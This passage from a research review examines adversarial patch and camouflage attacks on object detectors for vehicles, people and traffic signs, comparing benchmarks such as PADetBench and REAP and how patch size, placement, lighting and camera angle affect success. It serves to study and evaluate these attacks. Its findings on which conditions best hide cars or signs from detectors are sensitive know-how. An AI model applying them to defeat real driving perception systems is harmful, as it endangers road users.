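Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, moved patches much further. They trained three existing attacks on YOLOv2 with the patch in the top-left corner, then tested them with it in the bottom-right corner. They took the photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 20 object classes, and chose ones where the patch never touched an object of interest. They report AP for the class "person", with and without counting the false boxes that appear on the patch. The table gives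 the AP loss in points.

| Attack | Training corner, all boxes | Training corner, boxes on the patch removed | Opposite corner, all boxes | Opposite corner, boxes on the patch removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 4.7 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| Lee and Kolter | 65.6 | 1.8 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| Saha and colleagues | 16.8 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The large apparent effect of Lee and Kolter's attack in this test came almost entirely from false boxes on the patch. The patch filled the output with confident boxes around itself but left the real people nearly as detectable as before. The attack by Saha and colleagues did hide people. In the corner where it was trained, it pushed the score for "person" towards zero in almost a quarter of the picture, but it lost about three quarters of its effect when the patch moved to the opposite corner.

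The two corners required different sets of photographs, with clean APs of 76.1% and 80.0%, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate position. Labarbarie and colleagues tested no positions between the corners. Given the one-pixel result on YOLOv3, most of the loss may have come from moving the patch off its training position at all, rather than from how far it moved.

A patch's effect can vary greatly with its position within a single picture, which average results can obscure. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) set out to paste ready-made patches at every second pixel of ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. A patch designed to produce the label "plate" and covering 5% of the picture caused an error in 39% of images when placed at random, but in 84% of images at least one position caused an error. With a patch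 of 10 × 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the area, at least one position still caused an error in 69% of images.

An attacker who can try thousands of positions on a known picture therefore has a great advantage, but the best result from so many attempts is a poor guide to how well a patch works when the camera could be anywhere. Kimhi and colleagues also found that placing the patch on the main object raised the error rate from 39% to 46%. They counted any wrong answer as a success and did not compare the patch with a plain square, so covering the object may account for some or all of the increase.

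### The size of a patch that touches nothing

Larger patches work better in practically every study, but often simply because they cover more of the object. *DAP* (2023) tested patches from 0.3 to 0.6 of the size of a person's box and gives this explanation for the stronger effect of the larger ones. To measure how much a larger size helps the pattern itself, a researcher has to keep the patch off the object or subtract the effect of a plain patch.

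In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a square patch in the top-left corner of PASCAL VOC photographs and tried to make YOLOv2 miss objects of one class elsewhere in the picture. They used only photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, and they removed false boxes on the patch before calculating AP. The mAP was 76.0% without a patch, 76.3% with a white square and 76.2% with a square of random noise, so any loss under attack comes from the computed pattern.

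The attack took two forms. The per-image form used a new patch computed for each photograph. The universal form used one patch per class, computed on half of the photographs and tested on the other half, which is closer to what a printed patch has to do. A supplement by Saha and colleagues gives the results for three sizes in images of 416 × 416 pixels.

| Patch | Share of the picture | mAP, per-image patches | mAP, universal patches |
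|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| 50 × 50 | 1.4% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| 75 × 75 | 3.3% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 100 × 100 | 5.8% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The universal patch had almost no effect at 50 pixels but lowered the detector's score by 20.6 points at 100, so quadrupling its area multiplied its effect by about 54. Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw a similar rise, with success below 50% for patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels and above 90% at 100 × 100, though they used only eight images. Fendley and colleagues found that the steep decline for their classifier patches came at a larger size, about 30% of the image's edge. The threshold depends on the model and the task, but in all three cases the effect shrinks much faster than the area once the patch is small. This supports the prediction that gain drops quickly with distance.

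This threshold is an average, and the patch size needed varies from picture to picture. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that enlarges its patch step by step until it succeeds against YOLO, Faster R-CNN or the transformer-based YOLOS. Many images needed only a small or moderate patch, and the largest sizes were used mainly on images where smaller patches had failed.

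Saha and colleagues also tested why a patch in the corner can affect a distant object. They shrank the receptive field of YOLOv2 by making its later layers process only one cell at a time. This version scored 59.55% without an attack and 59.57% with one, so the corner patch had almost no effect, as expected from the argument about receptive fields. However, its accuracy without an attack was 17 points lower than that of the standard YOLOv2, since detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it.

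### Twenty classes compared

The same experiment gives an unusually complete comparison of object types. The table shows the AP for each class under the universal attack, ordered by the share of clean AP lost to the largest patch. The last column shows the share lost to the per-image attack at the same size.

| Class | Test images | Clean AP | 50 px | 75 px | 100 px | Share lost, universal | Share lost, per-image |
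|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 68 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 29.7 | 63% | 46% |
| Train | 74 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 42.1 | 52% | 42% |
| Bird | 91 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 73.9 | 39.7 | 49% | 41% |
| Boat | 57 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 59.9 | 34.1 | 47% | 42% |
| Cat | 80 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 68.6 | 44.4 | 45% | 29% |
| Television | 93 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 70.6 | 48.0 | 37% | 34% |
| Motorbike | 71 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 59.2 | 30% | 17% |
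| Cow | 43 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 28% | 37% |
| Car | 255 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 60.3 | 24% | 22% |
| Dog | 122 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 67.5 | 22% | 26% |
| Sheep | 36 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 80.6 | 69.9 | 22% | 31% |
| Bus | 51 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 65.2 | 19% | 26% |
| Potted plant | 87 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 46.2 | 19% | 33% |
| Horse | 86 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 17% | 21% |
| Bicycle | 95 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 71.5 | 14% | 12% |
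| Person | 643 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 14% | 21% |
| Chair | 227 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 10% | 16% |
| Bottle | 102 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 44.7 | 10% | 21% |
| Sofa | 136 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 72.0 | 6% | 20% |
| Dining table | 106 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 0% | 7% |

Each class had its own patch, so the table compares how easily a patch can make YOLOv2 miss each class. It does not show how a patch made for trains would affect the detection of buses. Saha and colleagues say that a patch against one class has little effect on the detection of others, but they report AP only for the class under attack.

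Clean accuracy does not explain the ranking. Aeroplanes and dining tables have almost the same clean AP, but the patch removed 63% of it for aeroplanes and practically none for dining tables. Across all 20 classes, the rank correlation between clean AP and the share of AP lost is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Some of the differences between classes are due to chance. The clean AP for sheep is 89.1% on the 36 photographs in the table and 79.9% on the full set of 73, so the choice of photographs can change a small class's AP by nine points. Each class also had only one universal patch, which may have been unusually effective or ineffective. Cats lost twice as large a share as dogs to the universal attack but nearly the same share to the per-image attack, so the gap probably comes from the two universal patches used. The overall order of the classes is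 more stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the two attacks. Aeroplanes, trains, birds and boats lead both lists, and dining tables come last in both.

The ranking also changes with patch size. With a 75-pixel patch, cows lost 14% of their AP and trains lost 3%. With a 100-pixel patch, trains lost almost twice the share that cows did.

Object size is harder to allow for, because Saha and colleagues do not report the sizes of the objects or their distances from the patch. Their selection of photographs gives a rough indication. They discarded photographs with an object of the attacked class in the top-left corner, which removed 52% of those with cats but only 14% of those with dining tables. Objects that often reach that corner are probably large, numerous or high in the picture. In the remaining photographs, cats are probably still closer to the patch than tables are, and a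 patch should have more influence on nearby objects.

Classes that lost more photographs to the selection tended to lose more AP, with rank correlations of roughly 0.55 for the universal attack and 0.35 for the per-image attack. Some of the apparent effect of class is therefore probably due to size and position, though class itself may also matter. The selection removed nearly equal shares of the train and bus photographs (43% and 44%), yet the universal attack cost trains 52% of their AP and buses 19%. The gap was smaller under the per-image attack, where trains lost 42% and buses 26%.

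In a supplementary experiment, Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2's objectness score, which all classes share, instead of the class scores targeted in the main attack. Aeroplanes and boats still lost 49% of their AP, and dining tables only 4%. If the class scores alone made some classes more vulnerable, this attack should have affected all classes about equally. The differences persisted, which suggests a role for size, position or the detector's reliance on surroundings, such as the sky around an aeroplane.

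*Breaking the Illusion* offers another possible explanation, that the tennis racket is hard to hide because rackets are rare in the detector's training photographs. Saha and colleagues' results do not fit this well. People, cars and chairs are the most common classes in their test photographs, and presumably in the training photographs too, but they lost smaller shares than the much rarer boats and aeroplanes.

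The size of the loss also depends on the collection of photographs. On street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, new universal patches reduced the AP for cars from 59.0% to 31.8% and for people from 51.7% to 34.2%. These losses of 46% and 34% are two to three times the shares lost on PASCAL VOC, but cars again lost more than people. Chow and colleagues reduced the AP of every class to almost zero on a version of YOLOv3 by altering pixels across the whole image. So dining tables can be attacked, even though a small patch in the corner does not work well on them.

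All these losses probably understate how many objects a working system would miss, because AP also counts boxes with very low scores. Saha and colleagues keep every box with a score above 0.005, and Labarbarie and colleagues keep every box above 0.0005.

### What a pasted patch leaves out

Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed the patches from their position experiments and showed them to a camera. No object's confidence dropped below 0.5, so the detector still detected them all. They then added colour changes, rotations of up to 15° and patch sizes from 60 to 120 pixels to the training. They report success rates of 56.1% for random placement and 35.8% for the growing window as real-world results. However, they describe the runs in terms of COCO photographs, so it is unclear how much of the testing used a camera.

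Researchers can simulate some camera effects, such as blur, on a computer. When Saha and colleagues slightly blurred the attacked images, mAP rose from 56.2% to 71.5%, most of the way back to its clean value. When they trained the patch with the blur included, the attack recovered fully and mAP fell to 53.3%. Testing pasted patches without blur can therefore overstate how well an existing patch would work through a camera, and adding blur only after training can understate what an attacker who trains for blur could do.

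Light is harder to imitate. *Breaking the Illusion* lit a scene with a coloured lamp and then tried to reproduce the result by adjusting the colours of an ordinary photograph. YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.40 with the printed patch under the lamp, but 0.14 in the closest digital imitation, so the imitation made the patch look far more effective than it was. The printed patch also stopped working when strong light overexposed parts of the image, while the pasted patch worked at every brightness tested.

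Pasted patches usually lie perfectly flat, whereas shirts crease and car doors curve. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a method that groups neighbouring pixels of the pattern into clusters so that the pattern survives changes of size. These patches outperformed earlier ones in digital tests, but in tests with real people they failed to fool the detector under most changes of position and orientation.

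A pasted patch is probably least realistic at oblique angles. Many digital tests only shrink a square or rotate it within the picture plane. Lennon and colleagues calculate the correct outline for a turned patch but leave the photograph behind it unchanged. A real sign or car would turn with its patch, reflect light differently and might be harder to detect even without the patch. Comparisons with patches rendered into real scenes suggest that pasting overstates the attack's success at oblique angles. Researchers need three-dimensional models of both the object and the patch to turn them together on a computer.

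## Tests in driving simulators

In a driving simulator, the researcher wraps the pattern around a three-dimensional model of a car, person or sign, so the pattern turns with the object. The software draws the view from a chosen camera position, accounting for perspective, shadows and hidden sides. The researcher can then remove the pattern and film the same scene again with the same sun, weather and camera path, so any change in the detections comes from the pattern. This is hard to guarantee with two outdoor photographs.

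Most of these tests use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) suggested evaluating evasion attacks in it in *Talk Proposal*. They had made the ShapeShifter stop signs and wanted a faster way to develop patterns than printing each one and testing it outdoors. One of their printed T-shirts made a detector label its wearer as a bird. When they copied the attack onto a CARLA pedestrian, it worked only from a limited set of camera positions and orientations. They then computed a new pattern in the simulator that covered the whole shirt, and it worked from further away. The proposal shows individual pictures but gives no success rates. Researchers have since used CARLA for complete driving runs, as in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), where a simulated car drove past an altered stop sign.

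### PADetBench and its two baselines

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *PADetBench*. They imported the patterns of 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs into CARLA and ran 48 detectors on the resulting images, for a total of over 8,000 evaluations. In the main test, each attack has 7,200 images, which combine three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. They did not recompute the patterns for the 48 detectors, so the results mostly show how well the attacks transfer to new models.

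The main measure is recall. Lian and colleagues consider it more direct than AP, because the error rate that an attack tries to raise, the share of real objects missed, is simply 1 − recall. They define the attack success rate as

ASR = 1 − recall with the pattern / recall without it

The benchmark reports recall as mAR50 and describes the 50 as a confidence threshold of 0.5. In the usual COCO scoring tools, the 50 refers to an IoU of 0.5, and boxes with very low confidence still count. If the benchmark follows that convention, its recall overstates what a working system would detect. The vehicle attack ACTIVE reduced the recall of ATSS, a convolutional detector, from 0.97 to 0.52. AP fell further, from 0.83 to 0.23, so confidence probably fell in many images where the detector still drew a box.

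The benchmark's two baselines are the same scenes with no pattern on the object and with random noise on it. The noise makes a large difference for vehicles. This table shows the published recalls for five of the eight vehicle patterns, averaged over all 48 detectors.

| On the vehicle | What the pattern was designed to attack | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.94 |
| Random noise | – | 0.82 |
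| ACTIVE | Vehicle detectors | 0.68 |
| CAMOU | Vehicle detectors | 0.73 |
| POOPatch | Depth estimation | 0.76 |
| RPAU | Vision systems on drones | 0.83 |
| 3D²Fool | Depth estimation | 0.90 |

Only ACTIVE, CAMOU and POOPatch beat random noise on average. The other five patterns, including three not in the table, left vehicles at least as easy to detect as noise did. By the benchmark's formula, these averages give success rates of 28% for ACTIVE and 13% for noise. ACTIVE's rate drops to 17% when measured against the noisy car instead of the clean one. The noise is also an imperfect control, because its changes to the surface are bounded in size. A strongly coloured but meaningless paint job might hide a car better.

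The advantage can disappear against recent detectors. YOLOv7 found 93% of vehicles with ACTIVE and 92% with noise. Lian and colleagues attribute such results partly to their harder test conditions. When they left out rain, snow, fog, darkness and distant views, YOLOv7 scored 41 with ACTIVE, 85 with noise and 93 with no pattern. These figures are close to those originally reported for ACTIVE.

The explanation does not fit every detector, though. PVT, a detector with a transformer backbone, scored 51 with ACTIVE in the easier conditions, but its AP in the full benchmark was about 36. If the two tables use the same measure, the attack worked better on PVT in the harder conditions.

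### Azimuth, camera height and distance

Lian and colleagues also varied one condition at a time, with about 100 images per pattern. Azimuth is the camera's direction around the vehicle (equivalent to the vehicle's yaw), and the height angle is how steeply the camera looks down. The next table gives mean vehicle recall separately for the 40 convolutional and 8 transformer-based detectors.

| What varies | Detectors | No pattern | Random noise | ACTIVE |
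|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | Convolutional | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Azimuth | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Distance | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Distance | Transformer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Height angle | Convolutional | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Height angle | Transformer | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Height angle made the largest difference. For convolutional detectors, ACTIVE lowered recall by 23 points more than noise did when the height angle varied, but by only about 2 points more when azimuth or distance varied. When another test varied azimuth and height together over a hemisphere, the convolutional detectors' mean recall with ACTIVE was again about 0.63. The azimuth and distance tests probably used a camera height at which ACTIVE works poorly, so changing either variable could have little effect.

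The difference between the two kinds of detector's averages does not show that attention itself makes a detector more or less robust, because the eight transformers differed so much from one another. In the azimuth test, nearly all of the transformers' loss came from PVT and DETR, the original transformer detector. The other six still found the car in at least 99% of images. In the height test with ACTIVE, DDQ and DAB-DETR found the car in every image, while DETR found it in 39%.

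Small differences in the table may also be due to the choice of the 100 views. Each image counts for about one point of recall, and all 48 detectors see the same images, so averaging over the detectors does not remove this source of chance. The benchmark also pools each test into a single number per detector, which matters more for an operational envelope. The predicted loss of attack gain with distance could be present in these images, but a recall averaged over all distances cannot show it.

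### From flat patches to whole-vehicle camouflage

A flat patch on a car's door drops out of view as the car turns, so attackers turned to camouflage, which puts some of the pattern on every side. They compute it by extending expectation over transformation (EOT) to camera positions around a three-dimensional model of the car. At each step, a differentiable renderer draws the car from a sampled position and calculates how changing each part of the surface would affect the picture. The attacker can then adjust the surface to lower the detector's score.

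An attack that covers every side of the car may still work better from some directions than others. The benchmark's results do not show whether this happens, because they give one recall for all azimuths together. If ACTIVE hid the car in 4 images out of 100, all 4 could show the car from the same direction.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates in CARLA by viewing direction. All the camouflages it compares had fairly high success rates from the front and rear, and from cameras looking down at about 50°, but most earlier methods became much weaker when a low camera faced the side of the car. The paper suggests that ordinary optimisation takes a shortcut by concentrating the effective parts of the pattern in small regions such as the front and rear.

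*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) offers another explanation. Its test ran YOLOv3 on images of a car in CARLA, taken from all azimuths and at height angles from 0° to 60°. The attack worked better from higher up, which the paper attributes to the tyres, which the camouflage leaves uncovered. They help the detector recognise the car from low angles but are often out of view from higher up. Both explanations could be true, and a test that also covered or hid the wheels would help distinguish between them.

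The threat from the attack therefore depends partly on the camera's height. A camera 1.5 m above the road, aimed at the middle of a car 10 m ahead, points down by only about 4°, which is close to the angle at which these camouflages work worst. A following driver sees the car's rear, where the camouflages work better, but a driver at a junction may see only its side. Cameras on poles or drones point down more steeply, at angles where the published results are strongest.

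*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the clearest figures on the effect of distance, although it attacks a vision-language model that interprets the scene rather than a detector. The camouflage succeeded 78% of the time at 5 m and 56% at 10 m. The paper attributes the drop to lost texture detail, which matches the prediction from geometry. It also tested cameras looking down at 22.5°, 45° and 67.5°, and success was lowest at 22.5°.

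*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) attacks systems that combine images from several cameras into a map seen from above and place three-dimensional boxes on it. The tests used 40 CARLA scenes for each combination of distance and azimuth. With the camouflage on, AP began to rise at a distance of 10 and fell again beyond 25. The researchers attribute the rise to the loss of fine detail in the pattern, and the later fall to the system's own weakness at long range. Without a clean baseline, a reader could mistake the later fall for the attack becoming effective again.

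*ComplicitSplat* (2025) avoids this problem by giving a clean result for each camera height. It tests a camouflaged car in a scene made with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small coloured blobs.

| Mean camera height above the car | Clean AP | AP with camouflage | AP loss | Share of clean AP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.218 | 0.033 | 0.185 | 85% |
| 16 m | 0.294 | 0.025 | 0.269 | 91% |
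| 20 m | 0.442 | 0.199 | 0.243 | 55% |
| 24 m | 0.349 | 0.050 | 0.299 | 86% |
| 30 m | 0.366 | 0.158 | 0.208 | 57% |

The loss does not shrink steadily with height, but this does not necessarily contradict the prediction from geometry, which assumed a detector that reliably finds the clean object. These detectors were far from reliable even before the attack, since they found the clean car least well from the lowest height.

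### Vehicles, people and signs compared

Vehicles seemed much easier to hide than people in the benchmark. Lian and colleagues report that attacks lowered a detector's average recall by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. The most effective pattern for people was AdvTexture, a repeating texture for clothing, with a median success rate of only 7% across the 48 detectors. DAP, NatPatch and the pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak* each had a median of 5%, and the other six attacks had medians between 0% and 3%. Noise alone lowered average recall by about 1%, so several of those six barely differ from noise.

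AdvTexture affected convolutional and transformer detectors about equally. Mean recall for people was about 0.72 with AdvTexture and 0.77 with noise for convolutional detectors, and about 0.69 and 0.75 for transformers. These figures combine all the viewing conditions, because azimuth, height and distance were not tested separately for people.

For signs, the benchmark varies only distance. RP2, an attack first designed for image classifiers, lowered mean recall from 0.92 to 0.88 for convolutional detectors and from 0.93 to 0.89 for transformers. ShapeShifter lowered it by about 0.01, and AdvCam had almost no effect. The benchmark has no noise or plain-patch baseline for signs, so part of RP2's 0.04 drop may come from covering the sign.

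The sign results are best compared with the distance test for vehicles, not with the full vehicle test. In the distance test, ACTIVE lowered recall for vehicles by about five points compared with a clean car, nearly the same drop as RP2 caused for signs. Most of the apparent gap between vehicles and signs therefore disappears when the tests are roughly alike. The two tests may still differ in their distances and scenes, so the similar drops do not show that signs and vehicles are equally easy to hide.

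The gap between vehicles and people has several possible causes besides the object's class:

- The attacks differ. Lian and colleagues point out that the stronger vehicle patterns take three-dimensional views into account, while most patterns for people are flat patches.
- The patterns for people mostly come from collections of photographs. Researchers commonly develop and test vehicle camouflage in CARLA itself, which may give it an advantage there. The T-shirt tests by Cornelius and colleagues fit this, since the pattern computed inside CARLA worked from further away, but that pattern also covered more of the shirt.
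- The models differ. Each attack's images in the main test show only three objects, so an unusual car or a person in dark clothing could noticeably affect the result for the whole type.
- The detectors start from different levels. On average they found 94% of clean vehicles but only about 78% of clean people.

The benchmark also includes a small test of how the area covered affects detection. The researchers had extended the patches for people over the whole body because recall changed little when only the front carried a pattern. For CornerNet, a convolutional detector, they report a detection rate of 87% both for clean people and for people covered in noise. AdvTexture lowered this to 81% when it covered only the front and 74% when it covered the whole surface, so full coverage more than doubled the drop in detection rate, from 6 to 13 percentage points. For VarifocalNet, the front-only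 version did no better than noise, at 77%, while the full version lowered the rate to 73%.

Area clearly matters, but it cannot explain the whole gap, because the patterns for people still did worse than ACTIVE after the researchers extended them. The benchmark is good evidence that published attacks on people transfer poorly to these scenes, but weak evidence about the effect of class. A better comparison would compute patterns for all three object types by the same method, cover equal shares of each object, and use many models of each type. This seems feasible, since CARLA has over 40 vehicle models and 40 pedestrian models.

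### Whether the simulator resembles a real camera

A simulated scene can be fully controlled and still be unrealistic. Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set, then reveal that all of them are simulated. This shows that people can mistake the game engine's pictures for real ones. It is weaker evidence that the pictures are realistic enough for testing detectors, since evasion attacks work because detectors respond to patterns that people ignore.

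Simulator tests also omit printing. The pattern enters the engine as a digital texture with exactly the intended colours, and no ink, crease or reflection alters it unless the researcher models that effect. The simulated camera may also lack the blur and processing of a real one. Both omissions should favour the attack. Other errors could work against it, for example if the engine's lighting washes out a pattern that its makers computed on photographs. It is therefore uncertain whether simulator tests overstate or understate the attack's effect overall.

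Tests with physical models check this only partly. *R-PGA* (2026) compares camouflages in CARLA by azimuth and camera angle, then prints them as stickers for a 1:24 scale model of an Audi. This test uses a real printer and a real camera, but a toy car differs from a full-sized one in its surface, its surroundings and how light falls on it. A direct test would put the same pattern on a real car and on an accurate model of it, then compare attack gain at matching angles and distances. Scenes reconstructed from real captures partly address the problem because their backgrounds come from real places.

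## Patches rendered into photographs and reconstructions of real scenes

A photograph of a real street contains clutter, light and camera processing that a simulator can only imitate. Researchers can render a patch into the photograph with the right shape and brightness and leave the rest of the picture real. But each photograph shows the object from only one viewpoint. A three-dimensional reconstruction, made from many photographs of one scene, lets researchers move the camera but adds its own errors. The REAP benchmark uses single photographs of traffic signs, and AdvScene uses reconstructions.

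### Fitting a patch to a real sign

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) annotates 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection. For each sign, software traces the outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and picks four reference points, such as the corners of a square. These four points determine the perspective transform that turns a front view of the sign into its view in the photograph, and the same transform places the patch. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transform that keeps parallel lines parallel. The researchers checked the annotations by hand.

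A second transform matches the patch to the light on the sign:

relit patch = α × patch + β

Here β is a low percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the gap between that percentile and the matching high one. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a shaded sign's 20th percentile is 0.2 and its 80th is 0.6. Then β is 0.2 and α is 0.4. White parts of the patch become 0.6, black parts become 0.2, and the patch loses 60% of its contrast.

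For the version published in 2023, Hingun and colleagues tested how realistic their rendered patches look. They photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and drew the same patch onto the photographs that lacked it. The perspective transform placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than a transform that only moves and resizes the patch. The lighting formula, with the 20th and 80th percentiles, matched the real pixel values at least as well as the alternatives they tried. The test doesn't show whether a detector responds to the drawn patch as it does to the printed one.

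REAP gives patch sizes in inches, which requires knowing how big each sign is. The photographs don't contain that information, so Hingun and colleagues assumed that each class of sign had the standard American size for expressways. A sign's real size can be quite different. If a stop sign they treat as 36 inches wide is really 24 inches wide, their 10-inch patch is equivalent to a 6.7-inch patch on the real sign.

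### Success by detector and by sign

The 2023 version has two sets of labels. The main benchmark uses 100 types of sign, and a simpler one, REAP-S, groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. In both, the attacker knows the detector's internals and computes one patch for all signs of a class. Hingun and colleagues define success as

ASR = signs found without the patch but lost with it / signs found without the patch

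A sign counts as lost if the detector misses it or gives it the wrong class. This is the conditional measure from the worked example at the start.

The table gives the average over the 11 classes for Faster R-CNN, YOLOF (a convolutional detector that uses a single feature map) and DINO (a transformer detector). The rows for drawn signs come from a simpler test, in which one clean drawing of a sign replaces the real signs.

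| Patch | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Real | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 10 inches | Drawn | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Real | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Drawn | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Real | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Drawn | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches threaten detectors less than earlier work suggested. They write that the smallest patch raises the share of missed signs on REAP-S by 8 to 12 percentage points, but the rise in their table is 23 to 32 points. On the 100-class benchmark, the rise is 11 to 18 points. The patches there may have been weaker because the attacker had only 5 photographs per class to compute them from, compared with 50 on REAP-S.

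None of the paper's tables includes a plain patch. This matters most for the largest size, because two 10-by-20-inch patches would cover about 72% of a square sign 600 mm wide. Plain patches of that size would probably hide many signs too.

Averages over classes also hide large differences between signs. The next table gives the attack's success on each class with the smallest patch. The shares in the second column follow from the sizes the researchers assigned to the signs.

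| Class | Share of the sign covered | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, drawn signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 80.1% | 49.5% | 100.0% |
| Triangle | 18% | 65.7% | 58.7% | 11.1% | 99.5% |
| Small diamond | 18% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Square | 18% | 80.1% | 65.6% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Circle | 15% | 26.2% | 25.4% | 23.8% | 98.8% |
| Pentagon | 10% | 26.0% | 41.4% | 18.1% | 39.4% |
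| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Octagon | 9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 41.4% | 50.8% |
| Large diamond | 8% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 84.8% |

(The pentagon's figure for drawn signs follows from the published average.)

Much of this ranking comes from the size of the sign. For Faster R-CNN, the rank correlation between the share of the sign that the patch covers and the attack's success rate is about 0.7. Diamonds give the cleanest comparison because only their size changes. The same 10-inch patch defeated Faster R-CNN on 89% of small diamonds and 6% of large ones. More than half of the signs are circles, and weighting the classes by their number of signs lowers the average success rate against Faster R-CNN from 39% to about 32%.

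Size doesn't fully explain the differences between classes. The patch covers about as much of an upside-down triangle as of an octagon, but Faster R-CNN lost 4% of the triangles and 28% of the octagons. The order of the classes also depends partly on the detector. DINO lost only 11% of upright triangles, while the two convolutional detectors lost around 60%.

The scoring rule may also affect the comparison, since a small diamond labelled "large diamond" counts as a successful attack, even though that mistake would affect a car much less than missing the sign. When Hingun and colleagues covered every sign completely with a 50-inch patch, a version of DINO that they had trained on patched signs still labelled 98% of the small diamonds correctly but failed on 94.5% of the large ones. They attribute this to confusion between signs of the same shape, which the model apparently recognised by their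 outlines.

The two versions of the paper show how much such rates depend on the attack. In the 2022 version, the smallest patch defeated Faster R-CNN on 2.5% of octagons, the shape of a stop sign. In the 2023 version, the figure was 27.7% for the same detector and nominal patch size. Hingun and colleagues changed the attack, the lighting percentiles and how they set the detector's score threshold, so no single change accounts for the increase. But a low success rate on real photographs can come from a weak attack as well as from a robust detector.

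### What simple simulation gets wrong

In the test with drawn signs, software puts the drawing at a random place in a photograph and rotates it by up to 15°, as was common in earlier studies. This test overstated the success of the attacks by 13 to 50 points on the three detectors, and did so most for YOLOF with the smallest patch.

Hingun and colleagues also argue that the simple test doesn't preserve the order of the classes, but their figures don't support this well. For the smallest patch, the rank correlation between class scores on drawn and real signs is about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF. The simple test fails mainly because its scores bunch together near 100%. In six classes, Faster R-CNN lost at least 97% of the drawn signs but between 26% and 89% of the real ones. The drawn signs therefore give a fair idea of which signs resist a patch, but not of how often the patch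 works.

The researchers left out one transform at a time and measured mAP under attack to find out which part of the rendering matters most. A lower mAP makes the attack look stronger.

| Rendering of the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective and lighting | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Lighting, but only moving and resizing | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| Perspective, but no lighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Leaving out the lighting made the attack look 14 to 17 points stronger, while leaving out the perspective changed the result by only 1 to 3 points. Perspective mattered more for some small signs. With Faster R-CNN, the simpler transform without perspective lowered mAP by 14 points for small diamonds and 9 for small rectangles.

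The lighting result compares a full-contrast digital patch with one that has the limited contrast of a real sign, so it doesn't measure differences between lighting conditions such as noon and dusk. It also depends on the percentiles chosen. With the 5th and 95th instead of the 20th and 80th, mAP fell by about 6 points for both detectors, more than the average effect of perspective.

Lighting explains only part of the gap between drawn and real signs. In the 2022 results for Faster R-CNN, the average success rate was 24.7% with both transforms, 36.5% without the lighting transform and 49.6% on drawn signs. Lighting therefore accounts for roughly half of the difference for Faster R-CNN and about a quarter for YOLOv5, the other detector in that version. The paper's introduction also lists patch placement among the strongest influences, but none of the paper's tables isolates its effect, so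 this claim has much less support than the one about lighting.

### Putting a fixed patch into a reconstructed scene

REAP has thousands of signs, but it cannot show how success changes as a camera moves past one of them. Yuan and Zhang designed AdvScene for this purpose. They want to map a patch's operational envelope, which they define as

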